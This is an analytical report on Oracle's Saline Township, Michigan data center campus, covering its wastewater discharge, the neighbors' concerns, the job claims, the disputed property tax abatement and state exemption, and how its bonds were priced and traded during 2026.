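The council worried mainly that the river is small. In dry periods, the flow at the Austin Road gauge is often only about five cubic feet per second, or 3.2 million gallons a day. A discharge of 20,000 gallons, the council's figure, would be about 0.6 percent of that, although the flow at the outfall may differ.

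Phosphorus is a more serious concern than the volume, because it accumulates downstream. If the treated water contained one milligram of phosphorus per liter, a common limit in Michigan, the campus would add about 60 pounds a year. That is a small amount for Lake Erie, but Michigan is trying to cut the phosphorus reaching the western part of the lake by 40 percent, and any new source makes this harder. Hoffman reported that EGLE acknowledged the discharge would make the river's water worse by some measures, while still meeting the state's standards.

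On December 3, Longoria (2026) reported in *EGLE approves wastewater treatment permit for Saline data center* that EGLE had approved the discharge of treated sanitary wastewater. The approval came about a year after Erickson had told the agency to expect an application, so EGLE did not rush the permit. The first building was due for completion at about the same time.

### What neighbors have seen, and what nobody has measured

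No one appears to have published measurements of noise, dust, light, traffic or well levels around the site since work began. Most press coverage describes what residents fear. In July they told Coster and Volcovici they were worried about the water supply, the power grid and the township's rural character. Tammie Bruneau, a leader of the opposition, said, "Most people aren't interested in some massive development here."

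Obando reported that around 700 tradespeople would work on the campus, which probably means hundreds of extra vehicles on rural roads each working day. Grading a site this large also tends to raise dust in dry weather. Without traffic counts or dust readings, nobody can say how bad either problem has been.

Effects on neighbors' wells should be easier to check, because the consent judgment requires monitoring wells around the property. Groundwater shortages already affect parts of Michigan, as Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) notes. But the finished campus's use of 20,000 gallons a day is only about 14 gallons a minute, little more than a household well pump can deliver. If neighbors' wells run low, pumping during construction would be a more likely cause.

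Noise could become a bigger problem once the data halls open. Cooling with outdoor fans saves water but can be loud, and the fans will run day and night. The judgment limits noise at the property line to 55 decibels, but that limit won't really be tested until Oracle starts running the equipment.

The companies have answered residents mostly with general assurances and money. A Michigan Public (2026) photograph shows banners on the construction fence reading "Low water-use by design" and "Real local benefits". At the June ceremony, Jeff Blau of Related Companies pledged $10 million to the Saline Recreation Center, partly to expand its aquatic center. The pledge is five times the size of the community investment fund in the consent judgment.

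Nine days later, the township approved a one-year moratorium on industrial development while it worked on its zoning rules, but work on the campus continued, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026).

In September Beatrice Fullen, Oracle's vice president of community engagement, told WJR she hoped to "continue this dialogue" about AI projects. Two months later, one of Oracle's co-chief executives said the tech industry had mishandled community engagement on data centers, according to *Data center news* (Blitchok, 2026). By then builders had been working in Saline Township for about a year.

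## Jobs and the property tax break, 2026

The companies behind the campus say it will bring Washtenaw County thousands of jobs and a large new source of tax revenue. In July 2026 the township agreed to halve Oracle's property taxes on the project for 12 years, which would save Oracle about $147 million a year. A neighbor has asked the Michigan State Tax Commission, which makes the final decision, to reject the tax break.

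### The job estimates

When Related Digital and Blackstone announced the financing in April, they promised 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 jobs on site and 1,500 across the county, Michigan Public reported. Oracle's fact page, *Saline Township, Michigan Data Center*, puts the construction figure at 2,500 to 3,000. It calls the 450 jobs permanent and describes the 1,500 as "support roles". The companies made all these forecasts themselves and don't seem to have explained how.

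The construction figure could mean the total number of people who work on the site or the most there at one time. Obando's report of around 700 tradespeople fits the first meaning better, since the crews who pour concrete leave before most of the electricians arrive. The countywide figure probably comes from an economic model that multiplies the on-site jobs, in this case by 3.3, to include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. The companies have not published the multiplier.

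No company appears to have released hiring figures by early December 2026. The lack of figures for permanent jobs is unsurprising, because no building was known to have opened. But contractors had been on the site for about a year and could have reported how many people they employed and how many lived nearby. Oracle says it will prioritize local residents and suppliers but has given no target.

Even if all 450 permanent jobs are created, they are few for a project this expensive. At the $43 billion valuation Oracle gave the township, the investment comes to about $96 million per job. The property tax break comes to about $327,000 per job per year. Oracle will save more in property tax each year than the on-site staff are paid, unless their average pay exceeds that amount. Including the 1,500 countywide jobs lowers the tax break to about $75,000 per job per year, which is still high for a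 subsidy that lasts 12 years.

These comparisons treat the tax break as a cost, which is fair only if Oracle would have come to Saline Township without it. If the break brought the campus there, the public gave up nothing, because farmland would never have produced the revenue. But the developer wanted this site largely for its transmission lines and sued to build there, so the tax break was probably welcome rather than decisive.

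### A law written for factories

The abatement's legal basis is a 1974 state law, the Plant Rehabilitation and Industrial Development Districts Act. The law was meant for companies that modernize old plants or build new ones, according to *Industrial Facilities Tax Exemption* (2026), a guide from the Village of Millington, Michigan. Lawmakers have since extended it to high-technology businesses, among others, which is probably how a data center can qualify.

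A company first asks the local government to create an industrial development district. It can then apply for an Industrial Facilities Exemption Certificate, which replaces the ordinary property tax with a lower one for up to 12 years. Oracle asked for a 50 percent reduction for the full 12 years on both real property (here, the buildings) and personal property (movable equipment such as computers). The land stays on the ordinary tax roll, but it is worth little compared with the buildings and equipment.

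Oracle gets the whole benefit of the property tax break because its triple-net leases require it to pay the tax on the issuer's buildings as well as on its own chips.

Gardner (2026) writes in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* that Michigan's local abatements "were created for manufacturers that create tons of jobs." A car plant with a $1 billion tax valuation might employ thousands of people. Data centers have far more expensive equipment and far fewer workers, so the same 50 percent reduction brings far fewer jobs. Gardner reports that the Saline Township abatement appears to be the largest local one in the state's history.

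### How $4.8 billion became $43 billion

The October 2025 consent judgment valued the project at $4.8 billion, according to *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026). By the time the board considered the abatement in July 2026, Oracle's figure was $43 billion, about nine times as much.

Oracle has not published how much of the valuation is buildings and how much is equipment, but the financing allows an estimate. Developing the campus costs about $16 billion, so at least $27 billion of the new valuation should be computers and networking gear. If the original $4.8 billion covered only buildings, equipment accounts for about 70 percent of the $38 billion increase, and higher building costs account for the rest.

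The equipment's share is probably somewhat larger than that, because the $16 billion includes land and very likely some interest, which an assessor would not count as part of a building. If taxable buildings came to $13 billion, for example, equipment would be $30 billion, the low end of Oracle's range for outfitting the campus. But if the $4.8 billion already included some computers, equipment's share of the increase would be smaller.

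Most of the increase seems to come from counting what Oracle will put in the buildings. It does not mean the project grew to nine times its original size, which the consent judgment would not have allowed.

### What the tax break is worth

At $43 billion, the campus would owe an average of about $294 million a year in property tax over the 12 years, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). Halving the tax saves Oracle $147 million a year. On July 14 the board first approved a much smaller tax break, which applied only to the original $4.8 billion.

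The township did not estimate what the cap would save. Bridge Michigan put the smaller break at less than $20 million a year, and scaling down the $147 million in proportion gives about $16 million:

| | No tax break | Capped at $4.8 billion | Full tax break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's yearly saving | None | About $16 million | $147 million |
| Yearly tax still due | $294 million | About $278 million | $147 million |
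| Saving over 12 years | None | About $200 million | About $1.8 billion |

The middle column assumes that the first $4.8 billion of property would be taxed like the rest. If the township had applied the reduction to buildings alone, the saving might have been larger, because buildings keep their taxable value longer than computers do. The yearly figures are averages, and Oracle's bill and saving should both be highest when the chips are new.

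### Who gives up the revenue

Township documents obtained by Bridge Michigan show where the $147 million that Oracle would still pay each year would go. A 50 percent break costs each public body about as much as it still receives, if the reduction applies evenly to all of them:

| Recipient | Revenue received, and about the same given up, each year |
|---|---|
| State and local education | $105 million |
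| Washtenaw County | $27 million |
| Others, including the township | About $15 million (the remainder) |

Saline's schools would not keep most of the education money. Michigan guarantees each district a certain amount per student, so when a district collects more local tax for its operating costs, the state usually contributes less. The campus therefore affects the state's school budget more than it affects local school funding. Township officials gave residents a similar explanation in autumn 2025, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*.

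The companies' earlier figures were much smaller. Related Digital estimated that the township's own property tax revenue would rise from about $754,000 a year to nearly $3 million by 2028, Saline Summit reported. In December 2025 Oracle promised at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million a year for area schools, according to Pitcock. Both figures predate the $43 billion valuation Oracle presented in July, so the township may collect more than either company said, even with the full tax break.

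The expected tax revenue is a good argument for the abatement from the township's point of view. Oracle said the campus would generate an average of more than $150 million a year in tax revenue, according to WXYZ's *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement*. This is close to the $147 million left after the reduction and far more than the farmland produced.

### The cap that lasted three days

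The board first considered Oracle's request on Wednesday, July 8. Residents packed the meeting to object, and the trustees postponed the decision until Tuesday, July 14. After nearly two more hours of comments against the project that day, they voted unanimously for the capped version.

Tim Bruneau, who had urged the township to fight the developer's lawsuit the year before, thought Oracle should get nothing. Michigan Public quoted him as saying of the billionaires and politicians behind the project, "They will continue to ask for more and more." Kurt Smith, an activist from Berlin Township, asked where the local wildlife's tax abatement was. Opponents of similar breaks elsewhere in Michigan also point out that the state already gives data centers a separate exemption.

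The consent judgment required the township to approve a 12-year, 50 percent property tax abatement. "To deny this and stop the development would be a violation," Tom Hammond, a trustee at the time of the settlement and now the township's supervisor, told the crowd, according to Bridge Michigan. The board tried to comply without giving away more than it had agreed to by capping the value eligible for the abatement at $4.8 billion, the project's valuation when the parties settled.

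The board also added a clawback clause that would let local governments recover the forgone taxes if Oracle did not finish the project or operate it for all 12 years. They could also recover the taxes if Oracle failed to complete promised site improvements. Published descriptions of the clause do not mention jobs, so Oracle could apparently keep the tax break even if it hired far fewer than 450 people.

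Kathleen Corless, the spokesperson for Related Digital's parent, immediately objected, saying the company was "evaluating the validity of the Board's actions" and considered them inconsistent with the judgment. On Friday, July 17, the board met again and voted 5–0 to remove the cap, leaving the clawback in place. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the township's attorney had warned that the cap violated the settlement and could expose the township to damages and legal costs. Some residents felt betrayed, while others agreed that the township had to obey the judgment.

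### Could the township have kept the cap?

The township's obligation to approve some abatement seems clear, since Hammond, the developer and the attorney all accepted it. The dispute was over whether the $4.8 billion in the judgment was a limit on the property that would get the reduction or just an estimate of the project's value at the time.

Oracle and Related Digital had the more natural reading of a 50 percent tax break. A percentage reduction normally rises with the value of the property, and the parties could have written in a limit if they had wanted one. But the township also had a fair point, because a board that agrees to halve the taxes on a $4.8 billion project might reasonably not expect to halve them on $43 billion, and the developer was much better placed to know what the computers would cost.

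No judge has ruled on the question. The board could have asked the circuit court to interpret its own judgment, which might have cost less than defending a claim for damages. But the board had little time, because the deadline for a decision was July 16 or July 18, depending on the report.

The township also had little to gain, because about 90 percent of the property tax goes to education and the county. If the cap had held, they would have received most of the extra $131 million a year, while the township alone would have paid for any lawsuit. The township could not afford to lose in court when it settled in October 2025, and it still could not.

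The cap would probably not have driven Oracle away, because by July the company had committed to the leases and the buildings were going up. An extra $131 million a year would have been substantial, about an eighth of the first-year interest on the bonds, but leaving would have cost much more. The larger tax break came too late to do much to encourage investment, and the best argument for it was that the township had already promised it.

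### The missing public hearing

On August 12, Kathryn Haushalter, the neighbor who had tried to join the zoning lawsuit, asked the State Tax Commission to deny the abatement. She and her attorney, Ellis Boal, based their letter on the procedure the township had followed, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

The 1974 law requires a public hearing before a local government creates an industrial development district. The township had announced one for September 10, 2025, but Boal says it never took place. After the board refused the rezoning that night, township attorney Fred Lucas told members on video that they no longer needed to hold the hearing. The board created the district on October 15, the day the court entered the consent judgment. Boal argues that the district is invalid because there was no hearing, and that Oracle could not apply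 for a certificate without a valid district.

The township's minutes list the hearing as held, according to Meerschaert (2026), in *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center*. But The Saline Post's *Live Reporting from the Sept. 10 Meeting of the Saline Township Board* supports Boal. A reporter in the room wrote that Treasurer Jennifer Zink moved at the start to postpone a hearing on a tax exemption, and that the motion passed unanimously. The township could have held the hearing later, before October 15, but there appear to be no reports that it did. The settlement required the township to complete a hearing, which suggests that the parties knew it had not yet been held.

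This claim is stronger than Haushalter's earlier one about a secret vote, because the video supports this one. The commission could still decide that the mistake was harmless, since residents spoke for hours at two meetings before the board approved the certificate in July. But the hearing was meant to let people object before the board created the district, and those meetings came nine months after it did.

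Boal says the township can't fix the problem by holding a hearing now. Construction may not begin more than six months before a company applies for a certificate, and Oracle's application gives February 6, 2026, as the start date. The deadline for a new application was therefore about August 6, six days before Boal and Haushalter sent their letter.

The six-month rule might even be a problem for the original application. The law gives a local government 60 days to decide, so the mid-July deadline probably means that Oracle applied in mid-May. Six months before that was mid-November 2025, and KBRA says construction began that month. Oracle's February date is defensible if the earlier work was only site preparation, but the commission might want to know what the contractors were doing in November.

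If the commission refused the certificate, Oracle would owe the full $294 million a year in tax, unless it found another way to enforce the settlement. The bondholders would hardly be affected, because Oracle, not the issuer, would owe the extra tax.

Boal introduced himself at the commission's next meeting, on August 18, and said he would speak about an abatement at a later one, according to the Michigan State Tax Commission's *DRAFT Meeting Minutes August 18 2026*. The commission was due to meet again on October 20 and, according to its *State Tax Commission Meeting Notice*, on December 15. No decision on the Saline Township certificate appears to have been reported by early December.

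### The state's exemption for data centers

Oracle may save even more from a state tax break that the township does not control. Michigan charges a 6 percent sales tax and a matching use tax on goods buyers bring in from outside the state. A law that Governor Gretchen Whitmer championed and signed in January 2025 exempts equipment for large data centers from both.

To qualify for the exemption, a data center must involve an investment of at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs that pay 150 percent of the region's median wage. The exemption lasts until at least 2050.

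There appears to be no official estimate of the exemption's value to this campus. If Oracle qualifies and buys between $27 billion and $40 billion of equipment that would otherwise be taxable, it would save between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion. That is roughly as much as the local abatement would save it in 12 years, and most of it would come as soon as Oracle filled the data halls. Oracle would save again each time it replaced the chips, which could happen several times before 2050.

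Together, the two tax breaks would be worth about $3.4 billion to $4.2 billion over the first 12 years, even if Oracle never replaced a chip. That is $7.5 million to $9.3 million for each of the 450 permanent jobs, of which Oracle would need 30 to keep the state exemption.

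## The bonds after the sale, May to December 2026

The issuer's $14 billion of bonds traded around par soon after the sale. By late July they had fallen to about 95 cents on the dollar, Advisor Perspectives reported. In late October they were at about 88 cents, according to 杨, who summarized a Bloomberg report for a Chinese financial news site.

| Date in 2026 | Price per $100 of par | Yield | Market value of all the bonds |
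|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on April 24 | $98.75 | 7.65% | $13.8 billion |
| Soon afterward | About $100 | 7.5% | $14.0 billion |
| Late July | About $95 | 8.1% | $13.3 billion |
| Late October | About $88 | 9.1% | $12.3 billion |

The yields assume the same repayment schedule as the earlier illustration. An investor who bought at 98.75 had lost almost 11 cents on the dollar by late October, or about 7 cents after counting half a year's interest.

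The October price appears to be the latest published, and it may be out of date. Ehsan (2026) reported in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent and Oracle's shares fell 7 percent. News that hurts Oracle's shares that badly usually hurts its landlords' bonds too.

### What a lower price changes

A fall in the bonds' price does not change the interest and principal the issuer owes, so only investors who sell realize the loss. An investor who paid 98.75 and keeps the bonds until 2045 will still earn 7.65 percent if the issuer makes every payment.

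The price matters much more to the next borrower. If a developer had tried to finance an identical campus in late October, with the same rent from Oracle, the same bond payments would have raised about $12.3 billion at a yield of 9.1 percent, instead of $13.8 billion. The owners would have needed $1.5 billion more equity than the $2.3 billion that Related Digital and Blackstone committed.

The developer could instead have tried to borrow the full $14 billion at 9.1 percent, which would have meant $1.27 billion a year in interest. The campus's actual rent is probably only about $1.2 billion a year in the early years, if it covers the actual interest 1.14 times, so Oracle would have had to pay more.

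Oracle therefore has a direct interest in the yields on its landlords' bonds. Its management has said that capital for its data centers "does not all have to flow from Oracle's side". Ehsan points out that relying on partners makes their borrowing costs part of Oracle's own.

The largest technology companies had kept borrowing despite higher costs. Creditflux's *Debt markets preach caution on AI as bubble worries grow* describes companies such as Meta as willing to accept worse terms to keep building. Meta can afford them much more easily than Oracle can.

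The sponsors of the Saline Township project also lose, because their right to repay the bonds early is worth little for now. Refinancing would replace 7.5 percent debt with 9.1 percent debt.

### PIMCO's sales

PIMCO had sold about half of its Michigan bonds by late October, according to 杨, who cites regulatory filings. It reportedly bought the bonds below the public issue price and sold them at prices higher than those in October. It was still one of the largest holders.

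PIMCO had also sold some of its bonds on Meta's Louisiana data center. It sold more than $1 billion within about a week of the October 2025 bond offering, The Real Deal reported. 杨 says PIMCO sold about $3 billion over the first six to eight months and eventually cut this holding by half as well. But $3 billion is only a sixth of the $18 billion PIMCO bought, so either it sold much more later or the filings cover only some of its holdings.

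The Michigan figures conflict in a similar way. Advisor Perspectives reported in late July that PIMCO still held about $10 billion. GMT8 Press said that in April PIMCO was planning a sale, but that probably refers to the $4 billion that other investors bought at the outset, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

If both reports are right, PIMCO sold about $5 billion between late July and late October, while the price was falling from 95 cents to 88. But US mutual funds usually publish their holdings about two months after a quarter ends, so filings available in October would mostly have shown holdings from the end of June, or August at the latest. It seems more likely that PIMCO started selling in May or June, near par, and that the $10 billion reported in July was the amount it had originally bought. The filings may also leave out accounts that PIMCO manages privately, in which case it could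 have kept more than half of the total.

The timing of PIMCO's sales affects whether it made money. Suppose it paid 97 cents on the dollar for $10 billion of bonds, sold half at par after two months and kept the rest. By late October it would have made $150 million on the bonds it sold and had a paper loss of $450 million on the rest. Interest of about $250 million would have brought it close to breaking even. If it had instead sold that half at 92 cents in September, it would have been about $350 million behind.

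杨's headline that PIMCO escaped the plunge overstates how well PIMCO did in either case. Still, PIMCO did much better than an investor who bought the same amount at the public price and kept all of it. That investor would have been down about $700 million after interest.

PIMCO's selling may itself have pushed the price down. PIMCO started with about 70 percent of the bonds, and a sale of $5 billion would be more than a third of the issue. Because PIMCO needs banks to find buyers, other investors would probably have heard that a large holder was selling.

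The firm became choosier about AI debt but still invested in it. 杨 reports that it turned down a large debt deal involving Broadcom and Anthropic, about $11 billion of junk bonds from SoftBank, and the loans for Oracle's New Mexico campus. But it took $4 billion of a SpaceX financing that will help pay for the company's AI business.

### How much of the fall comes from Oracle

Little of the fall seems to come from events in Saline Township. There are no reports that construction has fallen behind or that KBRA has changed its rating. The attorney general's appeal over the power contracts is a risk, but she filed it a week before the sale, so buyers knew about it when they agreed to the price.

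Oracle's credit got worse over the same months. S&P cut the company's rating to one step above junk in July, and Moody's kept its outlook negative in November. Oracle's interest expense rose 55 percent from a year earlier, to $1.4 billion, in the quarter that ended in August, according to Ehsan. Oracle had not reported a later quarter by early December.

The price of credit default swaps also reflected investors' doubts. Advisor Perspectives reported in July that the cost of insuring "the debt tied to the Oracle data center" had reached a multiyear high. The swaps almost certainly covered Oracle's own debt, because the campus's bonds were only three months old. Peck reported that the cost rose again on September 24, after news of Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico. Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were then trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

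Comparing the yield on the campus's bonds with the yield on Oracle's gives a rough idea of how much of the fall was due to Oracle. In April, the campus's bonds yielded about two-thirds of a percentage point more than Oracle's 2045 bonds. The notes Oracle priced on November 3 carried coupons of up to 8.65 percent. If that was the rate on the longest notes, Oracle's long-term borrowing cost had risen by almost 1.7 percentage points since early April. The yield on the campus's bonds had risen by about 1.45 points.

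By this measure, investors wanted a higher return for depending on Oracle for 20 years, whether they lent to the company or to its landlord, and were not singling out the campus.

The comparison may exaggerate Oracle's share of the fall. Oracle sold the notes alongside new shares during a bad week for its stock, so it may have had to offer an unusually high yield. PIMCO calculated that in November data center bonds in general yielded about 1.5 percentage points more than their tenants' debt. If that was true of the campus's bonds, their premium over Oracle's debt had grown since April. But Oracle's credit and general interest rates would still account for at least about half of the increase in yield.

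A half-point rise in government bond yields lowers the price of the campus's bonds by about four cents on the dollar, even if investors' view of Oracle doesn't change. High inflation tends to push those yields up, and according to Advisor Perspectives, US inflation was again higher than expected in October.

The bonds also fell further because their long maturity, which PIMCO had insisted on, made their price more sensitive to changes in yield. A five-year bond with a 6.5 percent coupon, like the one that financed the Nevada data center, would lose only about six cents on the dollar from par if its yield rose by 1.45 percentage points.

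### The force majeure notice and the New Mexico loans

Oracle's force majeure notice in September was about a different campus with a different owner. It still hurt other notes that depend on Oracle's rent, at least briefly, probably because investors thought Oracle might do the same to its other landlords.

The $18 billion of bank loans for the New Mexico campus rarely changes hands publicly, so it is hard to know what the loans are worth. On November 5 Bloomberg reported that a seller, which it later identified as the Dutch bank ING, was auctioning about $500 million of data center loans. ING did not confirm this. The package of a dozen loans included $25 million of New Mexico debt, Ehsan reported.

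Banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time, so the auction looked like a sign of stress. It could also have been routine, since many of Oracle's lenders had been trying to reduce their exposure since the winter. Nobody involved has said that any of the loans were in trouble.

Bids were due on November 19. Buyers in this kind of auction submit sealed prices, so outsiders learn the result only if someone discloses it. Even a published price would be limited evidence, because $25 million is less than 0.2 percent of the New Mexico debt.

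The Saline Township bonds had been trading for six months and had already fallen to 88 cents on the dollar. Ehsan overlooks them in calling the New Mexico slice the first Stargate-linked debt to face an open price test.

### Too many AI bonds

Bond prices can also fall when companies sell new bonds faster than investors want to buy them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $132 billion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. They had sold $93.3 billion in all of 2025. Their share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 6 percent to 11 percent. These totals apparently leave out bonds sold by special-purpose companies like the Saline Township issuer, so the full supply of AI debt was larger.

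Oversupply and doubts about the borrowers both lower bond prices, so it is hard to tell them apart. PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (2026) separates them by comparing the dollar and euro bonds of Amazon and Alphabet. The same company owes the money in either currency, so doubts about it should hurt both kinds of bond about equally. Among bonds with similar sensitivity to interest rates, PIMCO found that the dollar bonds had done worse, which it took as a sign of "demand fatigue" among buyers of dollar bonds.

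PIMCO also looked at six AI bond sales from the previous year that were bigger than the market had expected. The borrowers' existing bonds fell by an abnormal amount around each announcement, according to 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*. Oversupply could explain this, but a company also becomes riskier when it suddenly borrows more, so the comparison between dollars and euros is better evidence of oversupply.

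Oversupply therefore probably contributed to the fall in the Michigan bonds, but it can't explain all of it. Broadcom's AI-related bonds, which competed for many of the same buyers, were at about 96 cents on the dollar in late October, eight cents higher than the Michigan bonds. The comparison isn't exact, because the bonds may have different maturities and coupons, but investors' doubts about Oracle could explain much of the gap.

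### Doubts about AI, and PIMCO's case for a recovery

A pessimist would say that the bond price reflects doubt about whether Oracle's spending will pay off. In *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?* (2026), Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at PIMCO, explained why lenders have more to fear from such spending than shareholders do. In the model he used, when a company borrows to make a risky investment, its shareholders get most of the gains if the investment succeeds. Its lenders receive the same interest as before, but they share the losses if it fails.

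When he wrote this in May, the shares of the big cloud companies were doing well while their bonds lagged, as the model would predict. By late September, Oracle no longer fit that pattern. Its shares were down 30 percent for the year, according to Peck. If investors had thought only that Oracle was taking a bigger gamble at its lenders' expense, the shares should have held up better. Investors seem to have lowered their estimate of what the investment itself was worth.

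Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, rejected the comparison with a bubble. According to 杨, Gray argued that companies in a bubble build first and then wait for demand, whereas AI companies worry about building fast enough. Gray has a financial interest in the campus, since Blackstone's funds own most of its equity. But Oracle's AI chips were almost fully in use in the summer, which supports his argument for now, though bondholders need demand to last into the 2040s.

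In November Karoui gave a reason to expect data center bonds to recover even if building slowed. The Democratic Party had decisively won the midterm elections, and he expected permits to become harder to get. In *Pimco*, an article for the Italian news agency Radiocor, he cited data showing that about 45 percent of planned US data center capacity is in states that might tighten their rules. He did not expect all of those projects to fail. Developers could delay, move or redesign them, and would never have built some of them anyway.

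If developers build more slowly, they will sell fewer new bonds each year, leaving investors more money for existing bonds. Computing capacity will also stay scarce, which keeps existing data centers busy and supports the prices they charge.

PIMCO's data suggested that a recovery had already begun. On November 10, investment-grade bonds on data centers leased by the largest cloud companies yielded about 146 basis points more than the tenants' own bonds, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). The gap had been almost 180 basis points in late September, and Karoui expected it to narrow further.

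PIMCO would profit if other investors believed this, because it still owned billions of dollars of these bonds. The argument is still reasonable, and it fits the Saline Township campus quite well, since contractors had been at work there for a year and a new competitor might struggle to get the same permits. Karoui also preferred bonds whose contracts keep the tenant financially responsible when construction runs late. Oracle's rent in Saline Township starts on fixed dates, which provides that kind of protection, although the leases could contain unpublished exceptions.

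The argument fits Oracle much less well. Karoui thought slower building would favor cloud companies with strong balance sheets and varied sources of profit. He warned that a company still has to pay for its leases and chips when a site opens late, and that the chips may lose value before they generate any revenue. 金融界 reports that PIMCO was more cautious about heavily indebted infrastructure providers for this reason. Oracle is one of the large cloud companies, but it has some of the same problems because of its debts and unfinished Stargate sites.

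Karoui was also describing a gradual slowdown. He said on a podcast that the biggest risk to markets and the economy was an unwinding of the AI spending boom, according to ION Analytics' *PIMCO multi-asset credit strategist on the AI infrastructure buildout versus adoption*. If the boom unwound, there would be fewer new bonds, but investors would have much less reason to want the old ones.

Even if Karoui is right, the effect on the Michigan bonds could be modest. If their premium over Oracle's debt narrowed by another 34 basis points, as much as the average did between September and November, their price would rise from 88 cents to a little over 90. For the price to return to 98.75, their yield would have to fall by about 145 basis points, almost exactly the whole average premium in November. Investors are unlikely to consider a landlord's bonds as safe and easy to sell as the tenant's own,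 so a full recovery would also require Oracle's borrowing costs, or interest rates in general, to fall.
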